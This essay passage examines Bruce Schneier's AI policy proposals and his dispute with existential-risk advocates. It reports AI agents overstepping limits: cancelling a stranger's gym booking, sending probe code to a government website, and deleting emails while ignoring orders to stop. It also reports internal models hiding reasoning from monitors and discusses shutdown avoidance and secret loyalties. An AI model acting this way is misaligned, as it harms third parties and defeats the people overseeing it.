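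Activity rules also have a gap if they cover only what customers do with a finished product. Agents that OpenAI was running for its own research attacked Hugging Face before any customer was involved. A law could make running such agents with internet access a regulated activity, but legislators would still have to decide which agents are capable enough to count, which brings back the problem of thresholds.

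Liability makes it cheaper for a company to prevent the harm its product causes than to pay for it, but this depends on how often the company gets caught. Suppose a hidden bias earns a company $50 million and regulators detect one such case in ten. A $100 million fine would cost the company only $10 million on average. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to make the bias unprofitable.

Schneier would add a fiduciary duty for AI assistants, the obligation that doctors, lawyers and accountants have to act in their clients' best interests. A company with this duty could not take a secret commission for recommending a hotel, even if the hotel was a reasonable choice. The client would not need to prove that a better hotel existed.

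Antitrust law, which Schneier on Security calls the government's strongest single lever over technology companies, is meant to keep competitors available. Data portability rules would then let users switch to a competitor and take along the information their assistant has about them. Schneier's latest list of remedies, published on November 30, 2026, even includes breaking up technology monopolies. These measures don't guarantee honest products, because competitors can all adopt the same hidden practice, as in the example of the two assistants, so achieving what Schneier wants also requires disclosure rules.

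### Senator Sanders's public stake

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public should own half of the largest AI companies. Under his plan, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would pay a one-time 50% tax on their stock by transferring shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). He wanted to give the public a say in how companies develop AI and a share of the profits.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, agreed with both aims but preferred other means. They argued that a government owning half of an AI company would profit when the company's value rose, and so would be tempted to remove regulations, tolerate the exploitation of workers and users, and suppress competition. They suspected that AI billionaires were open to the idea because they expected favourable policies in return.

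Their main precedent is Norway, which has the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. They say the fund's stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener, and that Norway's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. They don't say how large the stakes are or whether the fund's managers tried to use them to influence the companies. A country that earns much of its income from oil might also regulate the industry lightly without owning any shares, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of ownership.

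Ten days after their essay, Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. Each would issue new shares to the fund until it owned half of the company, so a company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million. Existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

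Nathan Sanders and Schneier had assumed in their objection that the fund's managers would pursue higher share prices as eagerly as private investors do. The bill partly addresses the objection by having a seven-member commission vote the public's shares and choose directors, who could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition or the environment ahead of profit without risking a lawsuit.

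But the bill would also set the fund's annual payout at 5% of its market value. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start at $7 trillion, so it would pay out $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. If a new safety law cut the companies' value by 20%, each person would lose about $200 a year. The commission might accept that, but Congress would hear from voters. The incentive Nathan Sanders and Schneier warned about would remain, although it would affect politicians more than the fund's managers.

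They would rather pursue the two aims separately, starting with taxes to share the wealth. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing the energy that data centres use, and others have suggested taxing tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Either tax would raise money without giving the government shares to protect. But a government that relied on the revenue would still want data centres to keep growing, so these taxes would create a mild form of the same conflict.

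Energy use is also a crude measure of social harm. If two AI systems each replace 1,000 workers and one uses half as much electricity, its owner pays half the energy tax for the same disruption. The tax is better suited to addressing pollution and strain on the electrical grid than lost jobs or concentrated power.

The bill was unlikely to become law, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

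### Public AI and the Swiss model

Nathan Sanders and Schneier propose public AI to achieve their other aim, shaping AI in the public interest. Schneier wants anyone to be able to use a public model and build on it. Free access to a company's model doesn't qualify, and neither does a government licence to use one. Schneier doesn't count an open-source model either unless the people who build it answer to the public. He and Sanders also distinguish public AI from "sovereign AI", a label that technology companies use to sell domestic computing infrastructure to governments without giving the public control.

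They compare a public AI assistant to a public option in health insurance. Private companies would stay in business but would have to match or beat the public product to win customers. For example, a company that showed ads and kept records of conversations would have to offer something better in return if the public assistant did neither.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier think Switzerland has gone furthest in developing public AI. Public servants and university researchers there built Apertus, a large language model, using appropriately licensed training data and existing public supercomputers powered by renewable energy. Sanders and Schneier say it is far ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in transparency, sustainability and compliance with EU rules, including copyright, but accept that it "doesn't seriously compete" with those companies' latest models on performance.

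That gap is a serious problem for the theory, because a public model puts pressure on companies only if their customers might switch to it. A programmer who needs the strongest model won't choose Apertus for its licensed data, but a town council that wants to summarise letters from residents might. A weaker model may do that well enough, and the council has to account for how it handles personal information. Public AI could therefore set a standard for routine work in schools and government offices long before it could compete for programmers.

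The gap may also be hard to close. Switzerland saved money by using computers it already had, while American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on new ones. After a model is trained, someone must also pay for computing each time a person uses it. A government could let people run the model on their own machines, but that would exclude many of the users Schneier wants to reach.

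Free open-weight models from companies already put pressure on prices. Apertus adds a public record of where its training data came from and a developer with no advertising to sell. Nathan Sanders and Schneier say it suggests how public institutions could push companies to behave better, but they don't name a company that has changed a product because of it.

### Who controls a public model

Public AI also gives the state a powerful technology, and Schneier's own theory implies that this will amplify the state's power. A government that ran a country's main assistant could read what citizens asked it or adjust its answers on political questions. Companies have reasons to do similar things, but a government also commands the police.

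Some features of the proposal reduce this danger. Private models would remain available, so citizens could compare answers. Schneier would also let universities and non-profits build public models, and he wants individuals to be able to own and run them. A government can't read conversations on someone's own laptop. But it could still influence how developers train a model, and publishing the training data might not reveal every deliberate bias. An independent board and several competing public models would help more than openness alone.

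All these safeguards need a government willing to limit itself, and Schneier has little confidence in the American one. He told Big Think that it "isn't functional in so many ways", and he wrote on November 30 that very little will get done as long as money controls politics. If companies can block a disclosure law, they can probably also block funding for a public competitor. Schneier has more hope for California and the European Union, which have at least passed AI laws. He and Nathan Sanders say American states could also build public models, which would spread control more widely but leave each project with less money to catch up.

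## Why he objects to agendas centred on existential risk

People who want Congress to restrain AI companies compete for its attention with people who want it to prevent human extinction. Schneier thinks the second group has the wrong priority, although he seemed to have joined it in May 2023.

That month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Sam Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Schneier also signed it.

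Two days later, Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence he had signed as a comparison: AI belonged in "the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and deserved at least as much effort as preparing for the next pandemic. He said he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and should learn not to sign group statements.

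This was still a serious warning, because pandemics and nuclear wars can kill millions of people without ending the species. But Schneier expected the danger to arrive gradually enough for people to see new risks coming. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who joked that before any malevolent superintelligence there would be less intelligent machines that were merely annoying.

In 2025 Schneier endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's research institute, published the endorsement in *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Schneier called the book sober and readable, and the risks of AI "very real". He added that "both skeptics and believers" needed to understand the arguments. One page of praise for Yudkowsky and Soares leaves out this addition,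 which makes him sound closer to their position. He doesn't say in either version that he expects extinction.

### Doomsayers, reformers and warriors

By September 2023 Schneier had become more critical. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, he and Nathan Sanders divided the people warning about AI into three groups. Doomsayers fear that a superintelligent system will destroy or enslave humanity. Reformers want to stop harms that are already happening, such as biased policing and underpaid data work. Warriors talk about terrorists and a race with China, some out of real concern and some for money.

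Schneier and Nathan Sanders sided mostly with the reformers. They didn't want to dismiss the "Hollywood nightmare scenarios" altogether, but warned against letting them distract from more immediate concerns. In July 2026 they used the doomsayers' term themselves, calling the concentration of power and wealth in technology companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today".

Concentrated power could be an existential risk in the usual sense if it became permanent, for example as a dictatorship that nobody could remove. Schneier and Nathan Sanders don't argue that it would become permanent.

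Their objection to the extinction agenda combines claims about attention, who gains from regulation and companies' motives. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Most of the 10,800 participants were American and the rest were British. Some read five news headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: AI as an existential threat, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. All participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

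The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI about a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, for its capacity to cause a catastrophe. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of present harms | Change in the first test | Change when repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
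| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 was clearly significant after statistical adjustment. The drop of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger repeat study. Participants in the final study also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

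This is good evidence against the idea that a reader has a fixed amount of worry. But reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from years of lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looked at politics and found little sign of distraction there either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes and other fake content. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. One of the paper's authors has a stake in the dispute, as he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development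 in 2023. The paper accepts that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning biased training data may do nothing about a system that escapes control.

A better way to test the distraction claim would be to track one legislature for several years and check whether bills on privacy or discrimination stall when bills on catastrophic risk advance. Until someone does that, the claim that catastrophic risk draws attention away from other AI harms is weak when applied to the public and unproven when applied to lawmakers. Schneier and Nathan Sanders themselves wrote in 2023 that civilisation is big enough to deal with more than one problem at a time.

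### Whom safety rules protect

In the same essay they noted that Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were asking for rules to protect the public from criminals and terrorists. Such rules would be expensive to follow, so they would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups.

The mechanism is plausible when compliance has a fixed cost. Suppose every developer must spend $2 million a year on safety audits. That is 0.004% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year, but 40% for a start-up that brings in $5 million.

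But large companies have often fought safety rules. Schneier and Nathan Sanders acknowledge that American firms lobbied to exempt their general-purpose models from the strictest part of Europe's AI law. The bill that Newsom vetoed focused on the largest models, and one of his reasons was the burden on California's AI companies. OpenAI also argued against regulation before it supported some binding rules in 2026. This looks more like companies resisting costly rules and accepting ones they can tolerate than like a plan to keep out competitors.

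A law can also spare start-ups by applying only to the largest models. That would require the kind of threshold Schneier and Nathan Sanders reject, but a rule that covers small developers will cost them money. Legislators could reduce that cost by charging for audits in proportion to revenue.

### Is safety mostly marketing?

The claim about motives comes from a 2026 Democratic congressional primary in New York, where political action committees (groups that raise money to influence elections) linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of the debate about "AI safety". Schneier and Sanders describe the OpenAI side as favouring American dominance and slow federal oversight without interference from the states. The Anthropic side wanted heavier regulation, which suits a company that sells itself as the responsible supplier. Schneier and Sanders conclude that both positions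 were "more marketing than principled concern".

Their explanation is that both companies profit from the idea that their products are so powerful that controlling them is the world's most important problem. That may be true, but a company can profit from an idea and also believe it. The spending shows that each company backed the policy that suited it, which it would probably have done whether sincere or not.

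Actions that people take against their own interests are better evidence. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen shares Schneier's priorities and worries more about people using AI to oppress others.

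*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Frightening leaks can also add to a product's mystique, so the report doesn't by itself refute the claim that such warnings are marketing, but marketing doesn't easily explain a call to stop training.

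Mills's sources also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which fits Schneier's account of company incentives well. A company's researchers can be frightened while its marketing department uses their fear.

Schneier has previously treated a company's motives and the dangers of AI as separate questions. When Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public, he suggested that hinting at secret capabilities was a good way to raise the company's valuation. But he added that "the truth is scary", because AI systems in general were becoming very good at breaking into software.

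He has more reason to object to one proposed remedy, which is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and give outsiders only products built on them. Some people see this as a solution, according to Mills. It might prevent some misuse, but it would give a few companies abilities that no competitor, university or government agency could use directly. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

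### Wishes that go wrong

Schneier agrees that AI systems do dangerous things nobody asked for. In *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), he describes an Australian named Andrew who had an AI agent book his gym classes. When he was fourth on a waiting list, he asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system let anyone cancel other people's reservations, and it removed the person in first place as a test.

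Schneier explained this kind of behaviour in August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In the published version, *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), he argued that people never state a goal completely. Someone sent to get coffee knows not to buy a plantation or snatch a cup from a stranger. An AI doesn't share all that context, so it may do what a request literally says but defeat its purpose. When one researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back.

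He used two old stories to distinguish two faults. King Midas asked for the wrong thing when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The golem of Prague, a clay statue brought to life to guard its neighbourhood, had a sensible goal, but nobody had limited what it could do to achieve it.

Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and run differently during them. Schneier thought an AI told to maximise engine performance and pass the tests could find the same cheat without anyone at the company knowing, so he considered accidental hacking by AI worse than hacking on someone's orders.

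Less than two months later, in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, Schneier (2026) wrote that he was "much more worried about human hackers enhanced with this technology" than about AI acting on its own. He doesn't reconcile the two rankings, though they may concern different things, since the talk included tax codes and financial rules while the later post was about cyberattacks.

In that post he also says he dislikes the phrase "going rogue" because it takes responsibility away from the people who gave the instructions, who often work for the AI companies. He had used the phrase himself in July, in the title of an essay he published with the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026).

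One of his examples is an OpenAI agent that news reports accused of hacking an Australian government website. OpenAI's agents were looking for the average public spending per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When the site blocked a download, one of them sent code to test whether the site would run it. The agents then got the file from another server belonging to the same agency. The file was public, so Schneier thought the headlines were exaggerated.

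He is right about the damage, but the agent showed no restraint, and a firewall stopped its attempted exploit. At a less well-protected site, a request for a statistic might have led to a real break-in.

### What responsibility can and cannot fix

Schneier wants companies to be responsible for whatever their agents say and do. Schneier (2026) accepts that this could make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable, and thinks that would be fine.

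But even with liability, engineers need a way to prevent an agent's mistakes. Schneier concedes that people still have to work out how to make AI respect unstated constraints. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) propose measuring the problem with a "genie coefficient", defined as how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. Buyers could then compare agents, and regulators could set a limit. But an agent that behaves well in a test might still behave badly elsewhere, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions.

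Some failures have causes other than an incomplete request. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes a safety director at Meta whose agent deleted her emails in bulk and ignored her repeated commands to stop. A court could still hold the agent's developer responsible, but better prompting is unlikely to be the whole answer, because her order to stop was clear.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, that reducing human carelessness and malice would deal with AI's existential risks. They reply that if every harm counts as human failure when traced back far enough, the claim is true but gives no guidance. Preventing a particular failure may still require research into how advanced systems escape control.

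Very large harms create another problem for liability, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion considers a project with a 1% chance of causing $500 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 trillion, but the company's expected loss is at most 1% of its value, or $10 billion. If the project is expected to earn $50 billion, liability won't deter the company. Nor can a court award damages after an extinction. Deterring such projects would require rules that apply before they start.

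### A system nobody controls

The best reply to Schneier is that a system nobody can control is dangerous whoever owns it. A public laboratory could lose control of an agent just as a company could. Breaking up OpenAI would weaken its owners, but each of the smaller companies might still build a system it could not stop.

The usual argument for existential risk and Schneier's account of genies both start from the premise that people can't specify exactly what they want. Swoboda and colleagues, like Schneier, illustrate this with Midas. The next step in the argument is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both help it finish the task. If the system also became far more capable than people, it could defeat their attempts to correct it.

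Schneier accepts the beginning of this argument but not its conclusion, and his main reason in 2023 was that people would see the danger coming. This has proved partly right. Agents cancelled gym reservations and attacked Hugging Face well before any system could overpower humanity, and people noticed. But Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Schneier's own warning about an undetected emissions cheat shows why early signs may not be enough.

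Ownership and control also overlap more than his division into factions suggests. 80,000 Hours advises people on using their careers to tackle global problems, and its *Extreme power concentration* places that danger among the most pressing in the world. The organisation's top concern is AI seizing power, but it thinks some of the same dynamics could let the people who control AI do so instead.

80,000 Hours describes a scenario involving "secret loyalties", in which a military AI appears to follow lawful orders but secretly serves one person or a small group. This is like the double agent Schneier describes, but with control of weapons. Technical audits that look for hidden goals might catch both a disloyal assistant and a system with dangerous aims of its own, so safety research can also serve Schneier's purposes. 80,000 Hours also argues that rulers with an AI advantage could entrench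 themselves for a very long time, an argument missing from Schneier and Nathan Sanders's use of "existential risk".

But 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on concentration of power caused by AI, so Schneier can fairly say that the safety movement recognises the problem he raises but does little work on it.

### Pauses and bans

The clearest practical consequence of Schneier's disagreement with the safety movement is his opposition to slowing AI down. In August 2026 he and Sanders rejected a pause in research, federal screening of the most advanced models, and moratoria on data centres. They want to steer AI towards public benefit without slowing its improvement. They think China's success with open-weight models shows that keeping AI secret, or promising to scale back its use, is futile.

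The Chinese models are good evidence against secrecy but weaker evidence against a pause, because an agreement between the United States and China could cover the training of new models while leaving published ones alone. Schneier has also criticised American companies for using competition with China as an argument against regulation, yet his own case against a pause relies on that competition. He assumes that China would carry on, though he isn't asking for an American victory.

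A pause might even reduce the concentration of corporate power. If the leading companies stopped training larger models for two years, public projects such as Switzerland's Apertus would have time to catch up. But a pause could also increase concentration if it protected the leaders from newcomers while they kept selling their existing products. The effect would depend on who had to stop and what they could still do.

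Senator Bernie Sanders, at least, has taken up the danger of superintelligence without dropping his concern about wealth. Three months after he introduced his bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning artificial superintelligence and creating a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

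Schneier's objections to a pause would apply to much of the bill, since an American ban would not bind Chinese developers. But if a ban held, no company could gain the power of owning a superintelligence, which should appeal to Schneier, given his worries about corporate control. The new agency would also need staff who could inspect AI companies and powers to compel them, much as Schneier's own proposals for disclosure and safety rules do. The ban alone would leave today's business model untouched, so a company could still use people's conversations with a chatbot to sell advertising.
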